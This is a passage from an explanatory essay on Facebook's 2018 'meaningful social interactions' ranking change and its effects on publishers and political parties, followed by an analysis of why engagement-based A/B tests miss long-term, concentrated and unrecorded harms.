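| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Attack, posted by a stranger | 0.06 + 1.20 = 1.26 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Attack, posted by a fellow group member | 1.26 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Attack, reshared by a friend | 1.26 | 1 | 1.26 |

The closeness multiplier keeps the stranger's attack below the photo, but it would stop doing so once a friend reshared the attack if Facebook counted a comment on a reshared post as an interaction with the person who reshared it. It is unclear from news reports about the documents whether Facebook did this. If it did, that would help explain why Facebook's researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

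Facebook used the points, or very similar numbers, to rank posts. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to interact with their friends about and show those higher. Merrill and Oremus report that the ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction as five likes from 2017 onwards, and a reply to a post as up to 30. Facebook had adopted part of the scale, then, before it announced MSI. That fits the company's comment to CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because ranking had already taken account of likes, comments and shares.

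Facebook's internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* shows MSI in use both as a metric and in ranking. The post is a plan to test ways of slowing inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. It lists MSI with sessions among the "core growth metrics" to check, and proposes removing from ranking a model that predicts MSI from later reshares. The post is undated but refers to a restriction that Facebook introduced in 2020, so MSI was still a core metric at least two years after the 2018 change.

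The ranking weights differed from the points, though. Merrill and Oremus report that the weight for live video, which Facebook wanted people to use, could reach 600 times that of a like, and the points scale has no such entry. Letham and Bakshy also ran an automated search for the News Feed weights that maximize MSI, which would have been unnecessary if the best weights were simply the points. The formula above leaves out a post's effect on what people do after responding to it, such as closing the app. Cameron and colleagues published most of an internal series explaining the metric but withheld two parts as sensitive, so the exact relation between the points and the weights is not public.

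Because the software was choosing posts for the MSI points they would earn, a rise in MSI was weak evidence that people's interactions had become more meaningful. In a 2018 Facebook test described in *Ranking by engagement*, some users got a feed without engagement ranking but with the integrity and variety rules still in place. Their MSI was about 20% lower. Their time spent was only 3% lower after ten days, but it was still falling. To learn whether the 2018 change had done people any good, Facebook needed a measure that the ranking formula was not built to raise.

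### Test results and surveys

Facebook tested the new scale at three different strengths on a sample of users before the launch. A company spokeswoman told CNN that this was standard practice. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, said a change this large needed "thousands of different ways of testing it".

The number of tests may have mattered less than what they varied. The change gave more weight to close relationships and heavy weight to comments and reshares. Tests that only raise or lower both weights together cannot show that one is helping while the other does harm. Internal memos later suggested this had happened. Content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than content from distant acquaintances, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed those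 benefits.

The change worked by the company's own metrics. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments but not reversed it, and had mostly improved the number of daily users. A November 2019 research note reviewing 2018 described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics". Metz reports that the note listed gains in social interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at feeds.

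The Journal and CNN reports conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report in the Journal that it fell, as Facebook had predicted. The reports may differ because the Journal's figure covers all of Facebook and CNN's only the feed, or because the tests come from different months. If the 2019 note is right about revenue, the sacrifice Zuckerberg had announced did not cost the company money that year. Haugen made a similar point in her 2021 television interview. Fortune (2021) reports her view that the 2018 change increased division, and that Facebook found it helped keep people coming back.

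The results were worse in India, where staff found in April 2018 that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They concluded they could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of MSI plus "appropriate amounts of video".

Zuckerberg had said that video was worse for people's well-being, but where well-being and the number of daily users conflicted, Facebook put daily users first. The note, as Metz describes it, attributes the decision to the loss of daily users and does not mention a finding that video was better for Indians than for Americans. One could still defend the decision on the ground that people in the affected countries use Facebook differently, since the surveys behind the scale covered only five countries. Zuckerman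 told CNN, for example, that people in Myanmar treated Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network.

Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said that the quality of their feeds had gone down. Hagey and Horwitz do not report what share said so or how any comparison group answered. A comparison would matter because people often say that a service has got worse after a redesign. Facebook may have had a comparison group, since the leaked documents listed by Cameron and colleagues include "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". A holdout is a group of users whom a firm keeps on an older version after a launch to measure its long-term effects. If the summer surveys came from that experiment, they would be as reliable as an A/B test, but the news reports do not connect the two.

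The surveys did not lead Facebook to drop MSI. The ranking team did lose some confidence in MSI in early 2019, but because it concluded that optimizing for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy. In written answers to US senators, Facebook (2021) said it would not consider a team successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content.

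### Publishers

In the 2018 announcement, Mosseri warned that Pages, the accounts of businesses and media outlets, might lose reach, and that the biggest losses could fall on those whose posts people rarely react to or comment on. Pages whose posts started conversations between friends would lose less. He gave live video as an example, since it drew six times as many interactions as ordinary video, and said that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. According to the unsigned notes in *Facebook webinar re*, Facebook's staff told news publishers at a webinar that a share was one of the stronger interactions and carried a high weight. A reader of the notes asked in the margin whether reach would now depend more on virality.

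Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from Comscore, which measures web traffic, showing that many publishers had fewer readers in the first half of 2018 than in the six months before.

| Publisher | Change in traffic |
|---|---|
| ABC News | −12% |
| BuzzFeed | −13% |
| Breitbart | −46% |
| Topix | −53% |

These numbers don't depend on the publishers' claims, but they include no comparison with sites that relied less on Facebook, and news traffic also varies with events. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covered a later period and compared 40 news organizations with 21 pages unrelated to news. Reactions to the news posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024 while reactions to the other pages rose, so a general decline in Facebook use is an unlikely explanation.

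The best-known complaint came from Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, who emailed a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018. He wrote that MSI ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly every white person has supposedly made. Facebook users shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of which attacked BuzzFeed for publishing the list or turned into arguments about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Junk science, disturbing news and gross images also did well, he wrote, and his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

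If each of the 16,000 comments in his example was long enough to count as significant and came from a stranger, together they were worth 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points on this scale, as much as 144,000 likes between friends. An article about animals that people enjoyed, liked and scrolled past could hardly score as high.

Peretti had an interest in blaming the formula, because his traffic had fallen and his business depended on posts that spread. Facebook's researchers could check part of his claim, and in November 2018 one of them wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher wrote that "with the incentives we create," some publishers would do the right thing and others would maximize profits at their audience's expense.

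The memo supports Peretti's claim that negative content did well. It is weaker evidence that the 2018 change was the cause, because the analysis, as reported, compared posts with one another rather than the same publishers before and after January. An article may get many angry comments because many people have clicked on it, and divisive headlines drew clicks long before 2018. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2017 report which found that highly political publishers were especially good at angering their readers, and a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

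Facebook's A/B tests could not show whether publishers were changing what they made, because a publisher posts the same article for users in both the treatment and control groups.

### Political parties

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported internally on what European political parties had told them about the change. The social media team of one Polish party, which the researchers did not name, estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". Parties said that engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically. Some, including ones that had become much more negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. The researchers had heard similar complaints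 from Taiwan and India.

The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Nobody appears to have counted the posts, and the team had a reason to blame Facebook for its own choice. Parties may also have gone negative because they were campaigning, since Poland held local elections in the autumn of 2018 and Spain held a general election a few weeks after the report. Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. The clashes alone could account for much of that rise.

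Interested parties could easily interpret the change to fit their own grievances. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. But by his own account, political videos began to do worse in mid-2017, about half a year before the launch.

The parties' accounts still deserve some weight, because parties in several countries told the researchers much the same thing, and admitting that they had turned to attacks was not flattering. Nina Jankowicz, who studied social media and democracy in Central and Eastern Europe at the Wilson Center in Washington, had heard from many parties in the region that the change made it harder to reach supporters directly through their Facebook pages. She said this gave them a reason to post things that drew comments and shares, often by provoking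 anger.

The effect on the amount of politics in people's feeds is less clear. In the 2018 test, people saw about 15% fewer political posts without engagement ranking, so the ranking was increasing the amount of politics they saw. In a three-month experiment in 2020, researchers working with Meta gave users a feed in order of posting time, and the share of political posts rose by 15%, according to *Ranking by engagement*. The first test kept Facebook's integrity rules, while the second used a plain chronological feed, which may explain part of the difference. Facebook had also stopped using downstream MSI for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, so its ranking probably favoured politics less by the time of the second test.

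Much of the evidence about this change comes from employees' posts on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. A former member of the integrity team, interviewed in Newton's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, complained that reporters presented the leaked papers without this context, although most of them are posts and comment threads. One data scientist's description of the change as "an increasing liability" is a single employee's judgment. The point values and test results are more reliable because they record what Facebook did and measured, and the company did not dispute them in its replies to the Journal and CNN.

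### Facebook's reply

Facebook defended the change in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. A spokesperson said that the change's name described its purpose, and that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. The spokesperson denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions," saying that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

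Facebook gave its staff a longer version, the memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, shortly before Haugen appeared on television in October 2021. The memo argues that polarization has fallen in some countries where many people use social media, and that polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps with no ranking. It puts the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about 0.05%, but concedes that everyone has "a rogue uncle or an old school classmate" with extreme views and that the change made people more likely to see their posts.

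The historical argument is a good answer to the claim that Facebook caused American polarization. An experiment during the 2020 election offers some support. Reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions", according to the title of a paper in *Science* listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. But Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the change gave publishers and parties a reason to post more divisive material. A decades-long trend in American politics does not answer that claim. The figure for hate speech does not answer it either, because a party can attack its opponents in every post without breaking a rule.

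"Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of News Feed ranking, told The Wall Street Journal. He said the integrity team existed to find those ways and reduce the damage. In August 2021, shortly before the Journal published its article, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company had decided that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

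## What engagement experiments fail to measure

Facebook's 2018 tests showed gains in comments and daily users, and those gains were probably real. But an A/B test measures only how a change affected the average user's recorded behaviour during the weeks of the test, so a firm can run its tests correctly and still launch a change that harms people. Statisticians have found ways to fill some of these gaps, but most take too many resources to use on every launch.

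### When a worse product scores better

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave people very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people who didn't find an answer searched again, and that they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant beside bad results. Bing's top long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so a team that launched any change that raised queries and revenue per user would have had a reason to ship the bug.

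To find a better metric, the engineers split the total into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Because a test fixes the number of users in each group, a change can affect total queries only through sessions per user and queries per session. More sessions per user suggest that people liked the results enough to come back, while more queries per session often mean they had trouble finding something. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments. For example, a hypothetical user with 10 sessions a month and 2 queries in each makes 20 queries a month. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22, but if the user then drops to nine sessions, the total falls to 19.8.

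In another experiment, Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users first put more effort into refining their queries and then gradually came back less often, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms.

Sessions per user is a harder metric to work with. Most metrics become more precise as a test runs longer and takes in more users, but differences between people in sessions per user grow over time and cancel that benefit. Bing found that the metric's confidence interval hardly narrowed over 31 days. A team that wants more precision has to put more users into the test each day.

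Counting sessions also suits a search engine better than a social media feed. People come to Bing with a question, and a good engine lets them finish quickly and return with the next one. A feed has no task to finish, and somebody who opens Instagram for the tenth time in a day out of worry about a post adds a session, just like somebody who returns because they enjoyed the first nine visits. The metric guards against frustrating users, but a product that makes people check it compulsively would also score well.

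A metric can rise even when behaviour has not changed. Bing added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result, which slowed the page slightly, and clicks appeared to go up. Several browsers often discard the message that records a click if the user leaves the page too fast, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Engineers can catch this by comparing browsers, because Internet Explorer always finished sending the message.

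### Effects that take months to appear

Adding ads to a search page usually raises revenue within days. Over the following months, people who keep meeting poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's engineers call ads blindness. Suppose that extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once and gradually teach people to click 8% less. If the learning follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days, revenue relative to the control group after t days is

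1.05 × [1 − 0.08 × (1 − e^(−t/60))]

On day 14 the extra ads earn about 3% more than the control group's ads. They break even around day 54 and end up earning about 3% less, so a two-week test would show a gain when the long-term effect is a loss.

The numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve comes from a study of Google's search ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) followed ten changes to the ads and found that exponential curves with a shared learning rate were a reasonably good fit for the changes in users' willingness to click.

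To separate this learning from the immediate effect of the ads, the researchers kept the same browser cookies in each group for the whole study, typically about three months, and then showed both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the treatment group had learned. To get a first result sooner, they also ran a second test that showed the changed ads to a fresh random sample of cookies each day, for that day only. Any gap between the fresh cookies and the long-treated ones, which saw the same ads on the same day, showed how far the learning had gone.

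Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, traced users' ad blindness to the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. Google gave quality more weight in its ad auction and cut advertising on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and O'Brien reported that this was good for both users and the business.

Sigerson and colleagues report that when Facebook cut notifications down to the relevant ones, users spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they were spending more time than the control group. A launch review after two weeks would have counted the change as a loss. In separate work, Instagram engineers stopped choosing notifications by how likely a person was to click and instead chose them by how much difference each one would make, since some people who click would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) says that Instagram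 then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

Reversals seem to be uncommon. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. Kohavi and colleagues found no Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect had turned into a significant effect in the other direction. But Facebook's notification test ran much longer than two months, and workshop participants named changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more likely.

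*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the short-term effect on engagement later reversed. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its penalties for low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

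Early losses probably turn into gains more often than the record shows, because firms stop tests that look bad. Kohavi and colleagues advised against extending experiments that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks. An integrity team whose proposal loses engagement in week two may therefore never get the three months it needs to show a gain.

Even if a ranking change's effect keeps the same sign, it can grow too slowly for a short test to measure in full. On social media, according to the workshop's participants, half of the effect on daily users takes about a month to appear. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, about 28% of it is present after two weeks. Under the sample-size rule, detecting it then takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

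Firms therefore try to forecast long-run effects with a surrogate index, a formula that estimates a later metric, such as daily users in six months, from early ones. Fitting the formula to ordinary usage records is risky because people with more free time are both more active now and more likely to stay, whatever the firm does. In a 21-month experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, forecasts fitted this way sometimes had the wrong sign. Past experiments are a better basis, but few firms have run enough long ones. An index can also stop predicting the later metric once staff start to optimize it. One participant gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

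A holdout group avoids the need for a forecast. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook keeps such a group away from all of its tested changes. In the earlier sleep example, 100 launches added about 2.4 percentage points to the share of users losing sleep. A survey of 20,000 people in the holdout group and 20,000 outside it would easily detect an increase of that size.

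Facebook used holdouts to check the MSI change. In a 2018 test, MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A survey of 100,000 people that year compared the new ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected a difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the new ranking itself did little to the average user's well-being within six months. The comparison does not measure the effect of changes in what publishers and parties posted, because those changes reached the holdout group too.

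### Creators respond after the launch

A test on a small share of viewers gives creators almost no reason to change what they make. Suppose a publisher can write a calm or an angry version of a story. Under the old ranking weights, the calm version gets 100,000 views and the angry one 80,000. Under the new weights, the calm version gets 80,000 and the angry one 120,000. The table shows the expected views when only part of the audience has the new weights.

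| Share of viewers with the new weights | Calm version | Angry version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% | 99,000 | 82,000 |
| One third | 93,333 | 93,333 |
| 100% | 80,000 | 120,000 |

In a test on 5% of viewers, the calm version still gets 17,000 more views than the angry one. The angry version gets more views only when more than a third of viewers have the new ranking weights. After a full launch, it gets 50% more views than the calm version, and publishers who track their views will switch to it, much as a Polish political party told Facebook's researchers it had done.

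Suppose that a fifth of all posts are angry before the launch and that publishers respond by raising that share to half. With the views per post in the table, angry posts make up 17% of what people view under the old weights and 27% under the new. The 5% test measures that difference, about 11 points. After publishers respond, the share is 60%, 43 points higher than before the launch.

A bigger test would not solve this. If it covered enough viewers to make publishers switch to angrier posts, the control group would see those posts too, and they would make up 44% of its views. The firm would measure a 16-point gap between the groups and assume that the control group's rise from 17% to 44% would have happened anyway.

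Experiments that turn engagement ranking off have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and that a 2022 paper found these users viewed about 38% fewer posts a day. Those users were still reading posts written for an audience with ranked feeds.

Creators' response to ranking can also hurt the firm. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a service that shows viewers only posts from their favourite category, regardless of quality. Viewers get the most relevant posts, but creators have no reason to put in any effort, so quality collapses. A test on viewers alone would detect the better match but not the collapse in quality.

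Prediction models cause a related problem, because the versions in a test often learn from the same pool of data. Each version then trains partly on what users did under the other, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls "symbiosis bias". A new version may also do badly in a small rollout because it has too little data or because creators have not had time to adapt. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that this often biases results towards the version with most of the traffic, usually the existing one. Such a test would underrate a change that rewards careful work, since much of the benefit depends on creators doing more of that work.

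One remedy is to divide the creators as well as the viewers. The Chinese firm Kuaishou did this on its video app Kwai, where each group of viewers saw only videos by creators assigned to the same group, so a treated creator's whole audience had the new ranking. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, used this design to test a system that looks for suitable first viewers for each new video. The number of creators posting each day rose gradually to 2.9% above the baseline after 21 days. This count did not cover the videos' content, which a firm would also have to measure to detect a turn towards anger.

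Dividing creators among test groups makes the feed worse, because each viewer has fewer posts to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), engineers at Snap, measured this effect in *The Price of Isolation* by giving every group the same ranking and changing only the number of creators. One group, with 10% of viewers, could see new and little-known posts from 10% of creators, while another 10% of viewers could see such posts from 70% of creators. The smaller selection cut viewing time on these posts by 12.3% and completed stories by 19.0%. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%. Across the whole feed, the losses were about a tenth as large.

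Their model treats ranking as picking the best match for a viewer from a pool of posts. If a few posts match a viewer exceptionally well, keeping only a fraction p of the creators costs

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where α is larger when exceptional matches are rarer. The platform's size doesn't appear in the formula, so growth doesn't reduce the cost. For viewing time the engineers estimated α at 14.9. Keeping the loss to 5% therefore requires p = 0.95^14.9, or 47% of all viewers and creators in each group, and Snap could run only one such test at a time. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

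Firms can sometimes randomize clusters instead, such as communities whose members mostly watch one another's posts. Creators in a treated cluster then face the new incentives, and their viewers keep nearly all the posts they would normally see. But the sample-size rule then applies to the number of clusters, not people. If the share of angry posts varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point rise takes 64 clusters per group, and detecting a 1-point rise takes 1,600. Some changes also break up the clusters during the test. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the example of a system that recommends new connections, which keeps altering the network.

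### Harm concentrated in a few users

In the earlier A/B test example, average time on the app rose from 30.00 to 30.25 minutes a day. Everyone may have stayed 15 seconds longer, or one person in a hundred may have stayed 25 minutes longer while nobody else changed. Reviewers who look only at the average would treat these cases alike.

Experts disagree about how often ranking changes affect some groups of users much more than others. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several platforms said they frequently saw large differences in how people of different countries, ages and levels of use responded. Others thought most changes had fairly stable proportional effects across users. Even equal proportional effects can hurt some people much more, because people start from different levels. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating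 disorder.

Harm to a small group is easier to detect if the firm knows which users to compare. Suppose one user in a hundred is unusually sensitive to late-night notifications, and a change raises the share of these users who lose sleep from 10% to 20%, while the share among other users stays at 10%. The share among all users then rises from 10% to 10.1%, and detecting that takes about 1.4 million survey answers per group. Comparing only the sensitive users takes 200 per group. YouTube has similarly focused on a small group in ranking, with a change to its recommendations meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

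Analysts who don't know which users are vulnerable have to search for them, and if they compare 100 subgroups at the usual 95% level, about five will show a significant effect by chance. They can require stronger evidence or repeat the test on the subgroups that showed an effect. But a firm usually has no record of who has an eating disorder, and compiling one would raise serious privacy concerns.

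### Harm that nobody records

Meta's main public measure of harmful content is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. In its report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%.

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, worked on user surveys. He presented the results in a 2021 email to Zuckerberg and in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. Of the users surveyed, 51% said they had had a bad or harmful experience on Instagram in the previous seven days. About 1% of them reported it, and Instagram took the content down in about 2% of the reported cases. Among users under 16, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the same period. Meta replied that prevalence metrics and user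 surveys measure different things and that it acts on both.

Meta is right that the prevalence of bullying differs from the share of users who see it, and arithmetic explains part of the gap. If someone views 1,000 posts a week and 0.05% of them, spread at random, are bullying, the chance of seeing at least one bullying post is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. A large share of users can therefore see bullying every week even when its prevalence looks negligible.

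The rest of the gap comes from what each measure counts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, software that detects harassment misses some of what users experience, partly because it makes mistakes and partly because the harm depends on context, such as the relationship between the two people. An unwanted advance may be a polite private message that breaks no rule. Counting user reports would not help much, since by Béjar's figures about 99% of people who have bad experiences don't report them. A redesign that made the report button harder to find would even seem to reduce harm.

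Meta could measure experiences directly with its TRIPS survey, which asked people on Facebook and Instagram about bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In 2020 Instagram compared survey answers with those of a holdout group and found that recent changes had made the bullying that people reported less severe but no less common.

Such a survey could serve as a guardrail metric for large changes. Detecting a drop from 13% to 12% in the share of users under 16 who report unwanted advances takes about 18,000 answers per group. Detecting a 0.1-point change takes 1.8 million, so the firm would again need a holdout group for small launches.

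Broad survey questions about people's lives are less useful for judging ranking changes. These changes usually move well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes 160,000 answers per group. An internal Facebook document called measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A participant in the 2024 workshop said that a narrow scope works better, since a platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers to teenagers but will struggle to raise general well-being.

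Even with more data, a firm would still have to decide how much harm to accept. Suppose a test showed beyond doubt that a change adds 0.5% to time spent and raises the share of under-16s who receive unwanted advances each week from 13% to 13.2%. On a service with 10 million users under 16, that is 20,000 more of them every week, and the people at the launch review would have to decide whether the extra time spent justified the harm.

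## Harm-reducing changes that were tested against engagement

When an integrity team brings a change to a launch review, reducing misinformation or distress is the goal and engagement becomes the guardrail. Engagement is a far more sensitive guardrail than a survey about sleep. Suppose a change lowers the share of users who lose sleep from 10% to 9.6% and also lowers time spent by 0.4%. A survey of 20,000 people per group would show a significant benefit about one time in four. If time spent varies between people as much as in the earlier examples, a test on 10 million people per group would show the drop in time spent more than 99 times in 100.

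Facebook told US senators in 2021 that many changes go through an Integrity Review before launch, in which staff from several parts of the company check them against integrity criteria. In this review, staff look for harm in changes that teams make for other reasons. Most public evidence about changes meant to reduce harm comes from Haugen's leak and a trial in 2026.

### Downstream MSI and the April 2020 briefing

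In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He wrote that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them. Staff later concentrated on downstream MSI, the part of the ranking that favoured a post if the software expected it to draw comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. In simplified form,

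score = viewer's own expected points + P(reshare) × expected points from later viewers

The earlier example of the holiday photo and the attack on a politician shows what the second term does. In the numbers below, the viewer's own points come from Facebook's 2018 scale, and the rest are invented.

| Post | Viewer's own points | Downstream points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.50 | 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 | 0.52 |
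| Attack, posted by a stranger | 0.38 | 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 | 0.68 |

The photo leads on the viewer's own points, but the attack wins once the software counts what other people may do with it.

Early tests showed that weakening downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020, according to Hagey and Horwitz. They do not report how the change affected engagement. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such fixes, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other subjects. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it but did not think "we could go broad". She added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

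That condition was hard to meet. If the predictions are accurate, ranking with the downstream term puts the posts with the most expected interactions first, so removing the term can't raise the expected total and will usually lower it. In the example, showing the photo instead of the attack lowers the expected total by 0.16 points. The decision therefore depended on how large a loss Zuckerberg would consider material, and no threshold or measured loss is public.

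It also mattered whose interactions Facebook counted. When the photo replaces the attack, the viewer's expected points rise from 0.38 to 0.50. The loss comes from the viewer's friends, who no longer get a reshared attack to argue about. In a test on a few percent of users, most of those friends are outside the treatment group, so comparing the groups would miss most of the loss and most of the benefit of fewer people seeing the attack.

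Limiting the change to civic and health posts only works if software can recognize them. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff who worked on preventing violence wrote that the software for recognizing civic posts missed many of them in at-risk countries. They planned to test removing downstream MSI for all posts there, slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, and demoting reshares of reshares. For a month, 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States would get one of these changes, and another 1% would be the control group.

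None of these three changes requires software to assess a post's content, and the staff thought this made them easier to defend. They reported that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. They intended all three for use in crises.

In August 2021, sixteen months after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook expanded its tests of giving comments and shares less weight when ranking political posts.

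Integrity staff took another proposal to Zuckerberg in April 2020, probably at the same meeting. According to TIME, they proposed demoting pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral, a tactic they called "manufactured virality". These pages received 19% of all views of posts by pages, but 64% of views of misinformation posted by pages. A view of one of their posts was therefore about 7.6 times as likely to be of misinformation as a view of another page's post.

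The staff predicted no loss of sessions or likes, although some researchers thought MSI might fall. After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, they set the plan aside in favor of projects with "a clearer integrity impact". He approved several of their other ideas, including demoting posts for individual users based on those users' own feedback. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told TIME that researchers had pursued the idea, that early results "didn't demonstrate a significant impact", and that the researchers had been free to continue.

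### The weight of an angry reaction

Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes, according to Merrill and Oremus.

In 2019, data scientists found that the angry reaction was "much more frequent" on posts containing misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* quotes a November 2019 memo that reports the same pattern for shares and "haha" reactions. Staff proposed giving the reactions that were common on such posts the weight of one like or zero, while keeping "love" and "sad" at four likes. An employee thought this would be easy and would raise "fewer policy concerns" than detecting toxic comments.

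At the last minute, managers dropped the plan to make the change worldwide. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types", but did not mention engagement in this explanation. Some employees had also defended anger. One called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes may depend on posts that make people angry. A second attempt later that year also failed.

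In 2020, further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. CBS News reports that a January 2020 memo lowered "angry" from five points to 1.5, which conflicts with a cut to four in 2018. Five was also the point value in the MSI metric, so the memo may be about that metric rather than the ranking weight.

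After the September change, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. The finding covers only the last cut in the angry reaction's weight, from 1.5 likes to zero. Nobody has reported how removing that weight in 2017, when the reaction was worth five likes, would have affected engagement. Facebook stopped counting single-character comments around the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement.

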